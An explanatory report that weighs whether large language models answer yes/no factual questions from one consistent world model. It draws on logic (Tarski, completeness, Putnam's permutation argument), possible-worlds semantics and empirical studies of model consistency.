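# Do language models answer factual questions from a single model of the world?

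## What the question asks

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. People use assistants built on these programs, such as ChatGPT and Claude, to look up facts. Many of their questions are truth-evaluable, meaning that each direct answer is either true or false. Yes/no questions of fact are the simplest kind. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether one objective world makes all the answers true or false, and whether a single body of information inside the program produces them.

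The correct answer to "Has the planet Mercury ever orbited the Earth?" is no, because Mercury orbits the Sun. But if the user first asks the assistant to speak as a follower of Ptolemy, the second-century astronomer who placed the Earth at the centre and had every planet travel around it, the assistant must answer yes to play the part well. If the user then drops both the role and the word "planet" and asks "Has Mercury ever orbited the Earth?", the answer depends on the subject of the conversation. It is still no if the subject is the solar system, but yes if it is spaceflight, because NASA also gave the name Mercury to its first crewed spacecraft, one of which carried John Glenn around the Earth three times in 1962.

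The assistant has now answered both yes and no to nearly the same question. The yes about the capsule is consistent with the no, because it concerns a different object. The Ptolemaic yes is harder to interpret. It is false as astronomy but accurately reports what Ptolemy taught, and it doesn't show whether the program still held the information that Mercury orbits the Sun while it produced the opposite answer.

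### How a language model produces an answer

A language model receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text and starts again. The model computes these probabilities through many layers of simple units, and numbers called weights determine how strongly each unit affects the next. Developers set the weights in pre-training by running the model over billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and adjusting the weights when its predictions are wrong. The result is a base model, which will continue any document, true or false, in the way it began.

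While the program works on a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, one for each unit, called its internal activations. These change with every token, unlike the weights, which stay the same from one question to the next. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains how weights and activations work together when a program recalls a fact. Words that refer to the Golden Gate Bridge, in any of several languages, push the activations in the same direction. Weights in later layers partly turn that direction into another one, which represents being in San Francisco, and this second direction makes the right next word more likely. Researchers can both read and change activations. When they amplified the bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet, the program brought up the bridge whatever the user had asked.

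Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. The developers format the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", let the model write the Assistant's lines, and adjust the weights to make helpful and accurate lines more probable. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from the AI company Anthropic, describes the Assistant as one of many characters that a base model learns to imitate. A character or author that a model imitates is usually called a persona. Many current systems also write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they generate these steps in the same way as the rest of their text.

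The model therefore uses the same weights to answer the plain question about Mercury and the Ptolemaic one. This doesn't show that it answers both from a single picture of the world, because one set of weights could contain contradictory pictures, just as one library can contain books that contradict each other.

### Three senses of "model"

So far, "model" has appeared only in "language model", where it means the program itself. Logicians also use the word for a set of objects plus an assignment of meanings to words, relative to which sentences are true or false. To avoid confusion, this report calls that a "structure". A small structure might contain Mercury, the Earth and the Sun, and assign two pairs to "orbits", Mercury with the Sun and the Earth with the Sun. "Mercury orbits the Earth" is false in that structure but true in one that follows Ptolemy and pairs Mercury with the Earth.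 A structure is a mathematical object, so a sentence can be true or false in it even if nobody has the structure in their head.

A world model is information inside a system about how things are, organised so that it can be used to answer many questions. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell notes that the term has no agreed definition. Her own is more demanding, since it requires a compressed model that captures causes and can be run like a simulation. She also describes a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT that ranks models by the questions they can help to answer. The lowest level is a look-up table of memorised answers. Next is a map of the solar system, which shows which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, or mechanical planetarium, also shows the planets' relative positions at different points in their orbits, and a gravitational simulator can work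 out what would happen if the Sun were heavier.

Mitchell finds little evidence that language models contain anything like the simulator. That hardly matters for the question about Mercury, because a map would be enough. Unlike the look-up table, a world model in the sense used here must contain information that bears on questions with no stored answer. The single-model hypothesis is that one such world model produces a language model's factual answers across all prompts. Under this hypothesis, the world model can be incomplete and wrong in places.

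### Two claims to keep apart

The question in the title conflates the semantic claim that one world determines which answers are true with the psychological claim that one world model produces those answers. The psychological claim is the single-model hypothesis.

Linguists and philosophers who study truth and meaning have mostly distinguished what sentences mean from the mental processes that produce them. *Truth-conditional semantics* (Carston) describes that approach as putting the relation between language and the world before the relation between language and the mind. *Semantic possibility* (Schwarz 2017) identifies meanings with sets of possible worlds and denies that these sets are meant to shed light on the cognitive processes behind speech. On this view, even a perfect semantics for a language model's output would not describe the model's internal workings. *Semantics and Truth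 Relative to a World* (Glanzberg 2018) criticizes the semantic claim itself. It finds something right in the slogan that truth is relative to a world, but argues that this relativity plays no substantial role in the study of natural languages.

The semantic claim can be true even when the psychological claim is false. Suppose a railway enquiry line has three clerks, each with a different timetable, one of which is out of date. Callers reach whichever clerk is free. Whether an answer is true depends on when the trains run, which is the same for every caller, but the answers don't all come from a single timetable.

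MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* reports on a generative model that gave good driving directions in New York. When the researchers closed some streets and added detours, its performance fell sharply. They then reconstructed the map that its directions implied and found many streets that do not exist, some of them joining distant intersections. The model had given directions that were right for the real city without having an accurate map of it. This example is weaker than the one about the clerks in one respect, because a map full of false streets might still be a single map.

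### The argument for a single world model

The idea that a system needs a picture of the world to handle language is older than the systems. The Universe of Discourse's *Language models imply world models* (2026), a blog post, traces it to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who reached it in the 1950s through his work on machine translation; the post itself treats the matter as an empirical question. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has put the modern version in strong terms. As Mitchell quotes him, a network that learns to predict text accurately learns "a compressed, abstract, usable representation" of the world that the text describes. Neither says in so many words that there is only one such representation. An argument for that stronger conclusion needs four premises:

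1. A language model's answers to yes/no questions of fact are true or false.
2. An answer is true or false only given an interpretation, which assigns meanings to its words, and a circumstance of evaluation, which is the world (and where needed the time or the standard) that decides the matter.
3. Across prompts the interpretation and the circumstance stay the same, and the answers fit together.
4. One internal body of information best explains the fit.

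If all four hold, it is reasonable to conclude that one world model produces the answers, though this is an inference to the best explanation, not a proof.

Premises 1 and 2 concern only what it takes for an answer to be true, so someone could accept both without having a view about what goes on inside the program. Premise 3 is false as it stands. Dropping the word "planet" can change the interpretation of the question about Mercury, and the instruction to speak as a Ptolemaic astronomer changes whose view the answer expresses. Premise 3 could be true only for prompts that have the same interpretation and ask for the same point of view, and it would take experiments to find out whether it is.

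Correct answers in such an experiment are poor evidence of a single model of the world, since even two encyclopaedias written independently would agree wherever both were right. Repeated mistakes are better evidence because the facts can't explain why the same mistake would appear twice. Wolfram and Schein used this idea to test gpt-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*. They found that it made the same mistakes regardless of the wording or language of a question, but that results were often inconsistent across substantially different prompts that drew on the same information.

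Newer and stronger systems look more coherent. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave a range of models 16 differently framed prompts about each of 500 cases in three fields: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment came out. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. From some of the answers they inferred one number per case, a degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and using two numbers per case did not detectably improve them. Weaker models were much less predictable. These results support the "fit together" part of premise 3, but only within each case. A coherent degree of belief about each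 patient, formed from details in the prompt, does not show that a model has one body of information about everything.

Another problem with premise 4 is that a coherent answer can have several sources. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Claude 3.5 completes a sentence about the sport that Michael Jordan plays. The words "plays" and "sport" raise the probability of sports in general, including football, while the name separately raises the probability of basketball and suppresses the alternatives. The sum of these effects produces the right word. Beckmann and Queloz regard such parallel mechanisms as the norm. If so, we can't infer a single source from a single answer, though the single-model hypothesis could still be true, since several pathways might draw on one consistent stock of information.

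Some answers may depend little on a model's information about the subject. Marks and colleagues report that when they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it worked out in its intermediate steps that this was correct, but answered no, then retracted that answer in the same reply. They attribute this to a strong bias towards "no" on simple arithmetic questions, perhaps because the model treats them as trick questions.

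### The rival hypotheses

The closest rival to the single-model hypothesis is that the program has default beliefs and role-plays other views without changing them. The default beliefs are what the assistant persona consistently answers when it has no reason to say otherwise, and the answers of other personas are performances. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) similarly describes a persona as a context-dependent layer on top of a wider worldview, though the beliefs surveyed concern such things as whether the world is safe or good. This rival differs less from the single-model hypothesis than it first appears to, because a single world model could also contain facts about what other people believe. A historian, for example, can answer for Ptolemy by knowing what Ptolemy taught, without having a second picture of the sky.

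According to the fragment hypothesis, a language model contains many bodies of information, each internally consistent and available only under some conditions. They may conflict, and the prompt determines which of them produces the answer. An early statement of the hypothesis is *LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World*, a post by the researcher David Manheim on the discussion forum LessWrong. He concedes that correct answers require information somewhere in the weights. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, named Darwin as the author of *On the Origin of Species* with a probability of 83.4%, although this alone does not show that it knew who Darwin was. Manheim also accepts the use of several models. For example, a biologist who wants to know what a hormone does to a patient relies on rules of thumb about hormones and leaves the chemistry aside. But he objects that language models switch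 between their models without notice and incoherently, as an improvising actor switches characters. He suggests that a program that can compute the kinetic energy of a bludger, an enchanted ball from the Harry Potter books, probably has no clear boundary between fantasy and reality.

A physicist commenting on the post was unconvinced. The answer in Manheim's screenshot had placed bludgers in the Harry Potter universe, and the physicist would have answered much the same way. The physicist blamed invented facts on post-training that rewards a guess over "I don't know", and asked whether Manheim was claiming language models have a world model or lack one. Manheim replied that they contain a number of implicit models of the world, but "it's not a single / coherent model, it's a bunch of fragments". He also granted that this does not explain everything, and that some errors arise because a program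 that writes one token at a time cannot revise a sentence that already calls for a citation.

The commenter has the stronger argument about bludgers, because an answer that labels fiction as fiction does not confuse it with fact. Support for the fragment hypothesis would require cases in which the program gives conflicting answers to questions with the same interpretation and circumstance of evaluation. The inconsistencies that Wolfram and Schein found in gpt-4o come closer to this than anything in Manheim's post.

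On the most sceptical rival view, language models have no world model at all, only learned patterns of text. They answer correctly when the training text contains the answer or something close to it, and they should fail where the text has little relevant material. According to Mitchell, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, among others, credits the success of language models to "approximate retrieval" from a vast store. The blog post *LLMs aren’t world models* (2025) gives the example of chess, where standard openings appear repeatedly in the training text but an amateur's weak moves do not.

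Othello-GPT is a well-known counterexample to the sceptical view, if that view is meant to cover every program of this type. Researchers trained this small program only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the state of all 64 squares from its activations almost perfectly, and when they edited the activations to alter a square, the program chose moves that suited the altered board. However, a closed game is much simpler than the world that factual questions are about. Beckmann and Queloz also cite preliminary work which suggests that Othello-GPT assembles the board from many local rules, some of which apply only when a player has just moved on a particular square.

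## Truth, interpretation and the logician's notion of a model

Premise 2 of the argument for a single world model was that an answer is true or false only given an interpretation of its words and a circumstance of evaluation. Logicians have a precise account of both, which begins with a definition of truth for very simple languages.

### Truth in a structure

In 1933 the Polish logician Alfred Tarski published a definition of "true sentence" for several formal languages. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions*, he required a good definition to imply, for each sentence of the language, a statement of the same form as "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". Nearly all the sentences he considered already had fixed meanings. In 1956 he and Robert Vaught published a version for sentences whose words get their meanings from a structure,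 and logicians today use a definition based on theirs.

Take three people: Ana, who is the tallest, Ben, and Cy, who is the shortest. A structure for talking about their heights has a domain, the set of things it covers, which here contains just these three. Each name stands for the person who bears it. "Taller than" stands for a set of ordered pairs: (Ana, Ben), (Ben, Cy) and (Ana, Cy). A few rules then settle the truth of every sentence made from these words:

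- "Ana is taller than Ben" is true in the structure if the pair (Ana, Ben) belongs to the set. It does.
- "Not S" is true if S is not true, and "S and T" is true if both S and T are.
- "Everyone is taller than Cy" is true if "x is taller than Cy" holds whichever person x stands for. It holds for Ana and Ben but fails for Cy, because the pair (Cy, Cy) does not belong to the set. The sentence is therefore false.

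Tarski could not work out the truth of every sentence from the truth of its parts, because the rule for "everyone" applies to parts such as "x is taller than Cy", which is neither true nor false until x stands for somebody. He therefore first defined when a choice of objects for the variables satisfies a formula, and then counted a sentence as true if every choice satisfies it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory*, calling a sentence true in a structure means that the sentence is true when we interpret it as the structure does. But a structure of this kind doesn't separate what the words mean from what the situation is, as premise 2 does. If we remove the pair (Ana, Ben) from the set for "taller than", "Ana is taller than Ben" becomes false. The new structure could describe a situation in which Ana is shorter, or it could describe the same situation with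 "taller than" meaning something else, such as "older than".

### Possible worlds and yes/no questions

Possible-worlds semantics separates the two. A possible world is a complete way that things could be, and the content of a sentence is the set of worlds in which it is true. The interpretation determines which set that is. Whether the sentence is true then depends on whether the actual world belongs to the set. If no two of the three people are the same height, the worlds differ in only six ways that matter here:

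| From tallest to shortest | Is Ana taller than Ben? | Is Ben taller than Cy? | Is Cy taller than Ana? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Cy | yes | yes | no |
| Ana, Cy, Ben | yes | no | no |
| Cy, Ana, Ben | yes | no | yes |
| Ben, Ana, Cy | no | yes | no |
| Ben, Cy, Ana | no | yes | yes |
| Cy, Ben, Ana | no | no | yes |

The content of "Ana is taller than Ben" is the top three rows. If Ben grew taller than Ana, the sentence would keep the same content, but the actual world would be in one of the bottom three rows. If "taller than" came to mean "older than", the content would change.

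The same table gives the meaning of a yes/no question. Charles Hamblin proposed in 1973 that a question means the set of propositions that count as answers to it. Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof proposed in 1984 that it means a partition of the worlds, which puts each world in exactly one cell. *Question meaning = resolution conditions* treats these as two families of theory, but for "Is Ana taller than Ben?" both give the same two answers, "yes" (the top three rows) and "no" (the bottom three). They differ on "Who is taller than Ben?" On Hamblin's approach, "Ana is" and "Cy is" are separate answers, and both are true if Ben is the shortest. The partition has four cells: nobody, only Ana, only Cy, and both.

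Some yes/no questions do not divide all the worlds. "Is Ana's sister taller than Ben?" presupposes that Ana has a sister, so if she has none, neither "yes" nor "no" is a true answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on questions reports the usual view that a reply such as "Ana has no sister" corrects the question and is not a direct answer. The "yes" and "no" cells then cover only the worlds in which Ana has a sister.

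A direct answer to a yes/no question is thus correct if it picks the cell that contains the actual world.

### When answers can all be true together

Suppose someone asks a language model the three questions in the table, each in a separate chat, and it answers "yes" every time. Any two of these answers could be true together. But no row of the table contains three yeses, so at least one answer must be false, however tall the real people are.

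First-order languages have names, predicates such as "taller than", connectives such as "not" and "and", and quantifiers such as "every", which range over the objects in a domain. The sentences in a set of first-order sentences are all true in some structure exactly when the set is consistent, meaning that no contradiction can be proved from it.

The easy direction is that if some structure makes all the sentences true, no contradiction can follow from them. This is because the rules of proof never lead from truths to a falsehood, and a contradiction is false in every structure.

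The other direction follows from the completeness theorem, which Kurt Gödel proved in 1929. It states that if a sentence is true in every structure that makes a given set of sentences true, then the sentence can be proved from that set. If no structure makes the set true, then a contradiction is trivially true in every structure that does, because there are none to check. By the theorem, the contradiction can therefore be proved from the set, so the set is inconsistent.

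Oddly, the three yeses pass this test if we look only at their form. A structure in which "taller than" stands for the pairs (Ana, Ben), (Ben, Cy) and (Cy, Ana) makes them all true. Nothing is wrong with such a structure in general, and it would suit "beats" in rock-paper-scissors. The conflict appears only once we add two rules about height. "Taller than" is transitive: if x is taller than y, and y is taller than z, then x is taller than z. It is also irreflexive, since nobody is taller than themselves. The proof is then short:

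1. Ana is taller than Ben, and Ben is taller than Cy, so by transitivity Ana is taller than Cy.
2. Ana is taller than Cy, and Cy is taller than Ana, so by transitivity Ana is taller than Ana.
3. By irreflexivity, Ana is not taller than Ana, which contradicts step 2.

Anyone who says the program contradicts itself has to supply these rules, which come from the meanings of the words. Logicians have long known that logical form alone may not show such connections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a textbook by David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann, who pointed out that "If there is a son, then there is a father" can't be proved until someone analyses what "son" and "father" mean.

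An inconsistent set of answers is not proof of an inconsistent world model either. A language model selects each word partly by chance, so one of the three yeses might be a chance result that it would not repeat. The result shows only that no single circumstance makes all three sentences true.

### Why consistency does not yield a single structure

A consistent set of answers doesn't always determine a single structure that we could call the program's picture of the world. The most obvious reason is that the answers don't settle every question. "Ana is taller than Ben" is true in three of the six rows, and even all the facts about these three people leave a fourth person's height undecided.

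More answers would not always help identify the structure they describe. The real numbers contain no infinitesimals, which are numbers greater than zero but smaller than 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. But the logician Abraham Robinson built a structure that does contain them and makes exactly the same first-order sentences true. Knowing the answer to every first-order question about the real numbers would therefore not be enough to tell which of the two structures the answers describe.

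The philosopher Hilary Putnam went further. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) he argued that even the complete truth about which sentences hold would not settle what a single word refers to. His argument works by permutation, that is, by exchanging objects for one another without losing any. In the case of Ana, Ben and Cy it goes as follows:

1. Start with the intended structure, in which each name stands for its bearer and "taller than" stands for (Ana, Ben), (Ben, Cy) and (Ana, Cy).
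2. Choose a permutation. Here, Ben replaces Ana, Cy replaces Ben, and Ana replaces Cy.
3. Apply it to the names. "Ana" now stands for Ben, "Ben" for Cy, and "Cy" for Ana.
4. Apply it to the pairs. "Taller than" now stands for (Ben, Cy), (Cy, Ana) and (Ben, Ana).
5. Check a simple sentence. "Ana is taller than Ben" now concerns Ben and Cy, in that order, and it is true because (Ben, Cy) belongs to the new set. The same holds for every simple sentence, because a pair belongs to the new set exactly when the pair that it replaced belonged to the old one.
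6. Check the other sentences. The truth of "not S" and "S and T" depends only on the truth of S and T, and "everyone" still covers the same three people. Every sentence therefore keeps its truth value, although every name has changed its bearer.

Putnam extended this to possible worlds by choosing a suitable permutation for each one. Each sentence then keeps its content, meaning the set of worlds in which it is true, but its words refer to different things. In his example, "A cat is on a mat" is true in the same worlds as before, although in the actual world "cat" now refers to cherries and "mat" to trees.

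Putnam argued that a causal theory of reference can't rule out the interpretation on which "cat" refers to cherries. The theory says that "cat" refers to cats because cats, not cherries, cause people to use the word. But the theory is itself just more sentences, and a further permutation can reinterpret "cause" and "refer" so that it comes out true under the unwanted interpretation as well.

David Lewis answered in "Putnam's Paradox" (1984) that this misunderstands what a constraint on reference is. An interpretation has to satisfy the constraint itself, not just make a sentence about the constraint true. Lewis's own constraint was that some meanings are more eligible than others, because some properties and relations mark real similarities and differences in nature. Being taller is such a relation, but the relation in step 4 isn't, since it holds between two people when the people they replaced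 differ in height. If "taller than" has to stand for real differences in height, only the intended way of assigning the names makes the answers about Ana, Ben and Cy all true.

Lewis's reply depends on the contested assumption that some relations are more natural than others, regardless of anyone's language or interests. If he is right, what words refer to depends on facts about the world as well as on which sentences people accept. Otherwise, explaining what words refer to is as much a problem for human words as for a language model's.

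Putnam's argument is less of a problem for the single-model hypothesis than it might seem. The intended structure and the permuted one are isomorphic, so they give the same answer to every question, and researchers don't have to choose between them to find out whether one body of information produces the answers. The choice does matter for whether the answers are about Ana, and so for whether a language model's words refer to anything.

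### What premise 2 requires of the speaker

Premise 2 concerns what makes an answer true, not how the speaker arrived at it, and the result about consistency doesn't change this. A pupil who ticks boxes at random on a true/false test might give consistent answers by luck. Some structure would then make all the answers true, because by the completeness theorem every consistent set of first-order sentences has such a structure, however the set was produced.

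A database is at the opposite extreme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says we can think of a database's state as a structure and a yes/no query as a sentence, with the database returning "yes" if the sentence is true in that structure. The structure is inside the system and produces the answers. If the database is out of date, a sentence can be true in the structure but false in the world.

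Premise 2 is equally true of the pupil and the database, so it cannot show which one a language model resembles more. Some psychologists think that people reason with something like small structures in their heads. The same encyclopedia entry calls this a serious hypothesis and mentions Philip Johnson-Laird's *Mental Models* (1983), but the definition of truth is not evidence for that hypothesis.

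### Applying the logic to language models

Several researchers have tried to apply these definitions directly to language models. Asher, Bhar and colleagues (2023) draw the most ambitious conclusion, arguing in *Limits for learning with Language Models* that no language model can learn the meaning of "every". They conclude that language models cannot grasp what follows from what either, since one sentence follows from others when it is true in every structure that makes the others true.

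They write structures as text. The string "a₁ is blue, a₂ is not blue, a₃ is blue" describes a structure with three objects, and an infinitely long string describes an infinite one. On their account, knowing the meaning of "every" means being able to pick out, among strings of any length, exactly those in which "Every object is blue" is true.

They then define learning in terms of probability. A program has learned the concept if, after a finite amount of training, there is a fixed threshold that all of the right strings and none of the wrong ones score above. But a language model calculates a string's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words, so longer strings get lower scores. If each step had a probability of 0.99, a string of 100 steps would score about 0.37 and one of 1,000 steps about 0.00004. Whatever the threshold, a long enough all-blue string will score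 below it.

This version of the argument proves less than it is meant to, because it treats the probability of a string as the model's answer to whether the string is true. A user who wants that answer would put the long list in the prompt and ask "Is everything blue?" The relevant probability is then that of the single word "yes", which need not shrink as the list grows.

In their second version, which does not depend on multiplication, a program has seen only structures with up to n objects and began with no preference among the possible rules. "All the objects are blue" then fits its training no better than "the first n are blue, and after that anything goes". With m further objects, each blue or not blue, there are 2 to the power m ways to continue. This resembles David Hume's problem of how anyone can infer a general rule from a finite number of cases, although Asher and colleagues say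 that their result is stronger because it implies a finite limit for each program. The weak point is the assumption that the program starts without preferences. A learner with a bias towards simple rules would choose "all", and people seem to do so after seeing only finitely many things.

If the argument were sound, it would matter for consistency, because a program that took "every" to mean "each of the first n" could accept both "Everything is blue" and a sentence saying that some later object is red. Asher and colleagues extend the conclusion using the Borel hierarchy, a classification of sets of infinite strings. In their view, a language model can learn a concept if some finite beginning of the string always settles whether the concept applies, as with "the first object is blue". They think a model cannot learn "every object is blue", because one exception refutes the sentence but no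 finite list of blue objects establishes it.

They tested programs from 2018 to 2023. They gave BERT-large, a Google model, ten short descriptions of two objects, such as a blue car and a red house, and asked whether everything was blue (or some other colour). It was right in the five cases where the answer was yes and wrong in the five where it was no. RoBERTa-large, a model of the same type from Facebook, also got every "yes" case right but recognised only 4 of 53 exceptions, and none in lists of five or more objects. GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT did better, though their answers changed from one day to the next, and they sometimes said that everything on a list was blue when the list left out the colour of one item. These failures are real but are weak evidence for the theory, because a habit of saying yes explains mistakes about two objects and a limit that appears only in long enough lists does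 not.

Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) propose a different approach in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*. They leave words such as "every" to a logic and ask the language model only about simple sentences. The language model determines whether a sentence such as "Ana is taller than Ben" is true, as a structure does in Tarski's definition.

Allen and colleagues expect the language model's answers to conflict, which would make classical logic useless here because any statement follows from a contradiction. For example, "Ana is tall" implies that Ana is tall or the Moon is cheese. If we add "Ana is not tall", it follows that the Moon is cheese. Allen and colleagues therefore use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every statement. They build on the work of Nuel Belnap, who in 1977 described how a computer should reason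 when its information is incomplete or contradictory.

The program that does the reasoning puts two requests to the language model about each simple sentence, one to verify it and one to refute it. The replies form a pair of values, with t for success and f for failure. There is also a third value, for replies that are unusable, but it never came up in the tests. Four pairs remain:

| Pair | Verified? | Refuted? | Meaning | Share with larger models, GPQA / SimpleQA |
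|---|---|---|---|---|
| (t, f) | yes | no | true | 21% / 23% |
| (f, t) | no | yes | false | 38% / 36% |
| (t, t) | yes | yes | contradiction, or "glut" | 30% / 31% |
| (f, f) | no | no | no information, or "gap" | 11% / 11% |

In this logic, these pairs determine the values of longer sentences. "Not" swaps the two entries. "S and T" counts as verified if both S and T are verified, and as refuted if either is refuted.

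Allen and colleagues prove that an existing proof method for this logic remains sound and complete when a language model supplies the values. Soundness means that the method derives only conclusions that hold under every assignment of pairs on which the premises hold, and completeness means that it derives all such conclusions. They make clear that the result does not cover whether the pairs are correct. The result also requires each sentence to keep one value throughout. A language model cannot guarantee this, so their system stores the first value it obtains for each sentence and reuses it. The proof would still hold if the stored values came from coin tosses. The apparently single, stable assignment of truth values therefore comes from the store and is not evidence of how the language model organises its information.

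Allen and colleagues tested the method on 400 question-and-answer pairs from each of two collections, GPQA (difficult science questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Half of the proposed answers were wrong. Six models judged them, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. The method gave a verdict when the pair of replies was (t, f) or (f, t), and otherwise abstained. For the three larger models, the verdicts scored 0.70 on GPQA and 0.74 on SimpleQA in macro F1, which gives equal weight to true and false items and has a maximum of 1. The same models scored 0.63 and 0.66 when they had to call every answer true or false. But the two-request method gave a verdict on only 59% and 58% of the items. Much of the gain may come from skipping hard items, and a fairer comparison would have let the simple method skip as many.

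In about three cases out of ten, the models both verified and refuted the same claim. Allen and colleagues take these gluts to show that the models' information is itself contradictory, which would strongly support the fragment hypothesis. But the gluts may result from the requests, since one asks the model to find support for a claim and the other asks it to find fault with it. A compliant model could do both without holding either view. On SimpleQA, in tests with one style of prompt, GPT models produced gluts 59% of the time and gaps almost never, while Claude models produced gluts 20% of the time and gaps 30%. Differences this large between companies' products look more like differences in how the models answer than in how contradictory their information is.

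Gaps are hard to interpret as well. In one example, the language model could neither verify nor refute that the discovery of America took place in 1492, which Allen and colleagues describe as incomplete knowledge. But the reasons it gave concerned different views of who discovered America, so it may have had all the relevant dates and lacked only a decision about what counts as a discovery.

Allen and colleagues also built a small collection of medical rules and facts, some deliberately false, such as a rule that benzodiazepines are not addictive. From 228 statements the system derived 712 more and asked GPT-4o about them. It found 92 gluts, including one for each of the 25 opioids that the rules classified as non-addictive, and continued reasoning about everything else. These contradictions were between the rules and GPT-4o's answers, so they show that the logic is useful but not whether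 GPT-4o's answers are consistent with one another.

Both projects assume that someone outside the language model can tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. Bae (2026), in *Phantom Paradoxes*, tested whether language models can determine this. In one of the paper's examples, speaker A says that B's statement is true, B says that C's is false, and C says that A's is false and B's is true.

Exactly one of the eight ways to assign "true" and "false" to the three statements works, although they look like a paradox and following the references from one speaker to the next only leads in a circle. Suppose that C's statement is true. Then A's is false and B's is true. But A claims that B's is true, so A's would have to be true as well, which is a contradiction. C's statement must therefore be false. That makes B's true, because B said that C's was false, and A's true, because A said that B's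 was true. C's statement is then false, as required, because it claims that A's is false.

For each circular system, Bae made a twin with the same solution but no circle by replacing some of the references with their values in the solution. In the example, C's statement could become "the constant FALSE and the constant TRUE are both the case". That is plainly false, so B's statement is true, and therefore A's is too. The wording hardly changes, but a reader can now work through the statements one at a time.

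The main test used 56 circular systems of four to six statements, each with exactly one solution, so "inconsistent" was always the wrong answer. Four open models answered "inconsistent" 31.0 percentage points more often for the circular systems than for their twins (95% confidence interval 25.9 to 36.2). They answered about 32% of the circular systems and 72% of the twins correctly. The effect ranged from 57 points for Gemma-2-9B to 12 for both Qwen3-VL-8B, the most accurate of the four, and Llama-3.2-11B, for which it was not statistically significant. Bae cautions that closed models and those specialised in reasoning may behave differently.

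Difficulty does not explain the result. Bae also rewrote each system as a list of constraints on numbered values, with the same solution but no statements about truth. These versions were harder, and the models got only 18% of them right, but the models called them inconsistent 36.4 percentage points less often than the circular versions. Another check compared the circular systems with non-circular ones to which each model assigned about the same probability as text. It adds little, because in 159 of 171 cases the matching system was the same twin as before.

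Bae also examined the models' internal activations with a truth probe, a simple classifier that had learned from arithmetic to separate true statements from false ones. At the end of the question, before the model had written anything, the probe could to some extent tell whether the correct answer for the twins was "true" or "false". It scored 0.69 to 0.85 on the twins, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but only 0.44 to 0.51 on the circular systems. The probe also failed on the constraint versions, so a missing value does not by itself lead to the verdict "inconsistent". Bae's explanation is that the models infer a contradiction when statements about truth refer to one another and the answer does not emerge step by step.

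If so, a language model's answer that some statements are inconsistent is poor evidence that no structure makes them all true, even when the answer is correct. Bae's materials included 36 circular systems that had no solution, and the models labeled 64% of them inconsistent. When Bae restated the same systems as constraints, the figure fell to 16%.

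## Whether a language model's answers have truth conditions at all

If a user asks "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" and an assistant replies "Yes, Sydney is the capital of Australia," nearly everyone would call the reply false, because the capital is Canberra. Premise 1 of the argument for a single world model is only that answers like this one are true or false, and the consistency tests in the last section rely on the same assumption. But a string of letters can be false only if it has truth conditions, which are the ways the world would have to be for it to be true. Some philosophers think that nothing a language model writes has truth conditions.

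### The argument from intention

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that what language models produce has no literal meaning, because words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produced them had certain intentions, and language models cannot plausibly have such intentions. If this is right, the reply about Sydney is neither true nor false.

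The case for the first premise begins with ambiguity. "A bat is stuck in the window" can be about a flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment. In one example, Sita sees the sports equipment in the window, mistakes it for the animal and says the sentence. Everyone else can see what it is and naturally takes her to be talking about the sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said was false. If they are right, her intention helped determine what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had a more sensible interpretation.

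They then extend the point to all words. Marks and sounds mean nothing in themselves and could belong to infinitely many possible languages. Conventions give them meaning, but conventions vary. In Canada "boot" means footwear, while in Britain it can also mean the luggage space of a car. Something has to connect a speaker to one set of conventions rather than another, and on this view only her beliefs and intentions can. These need not be conscious. A child who has never heard of a convention can still have an implicit intention, meaning that a thought with the right content explains what the child says.

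Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking that language models lack even implicit intentions. A model works with numerical codes for pieces of text, and the code for "bat" is the same whether the text is about animals or cricket. Models of the same design can process images, brain scans or proteins, so nothing in the numbers shows that they stand for words. Training also adjusts the model to predict the next token, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict tokens.

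The point about codes is weaker than it looks, because the code for "bat" is the same only at the program's input. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) explain that a language model then computes different numbers for each occurrence of a word, depending on the words around it. Training pushes the numbers for some occurrences of "racket" in a direction that makes "tennis" and "serve" more likely nearby, which separates them from the numbers for occurrences that concern noise. The program can therefore have the information needed to tell the two kinds of bat apart, although separating two senses is not the same as intending one of them.

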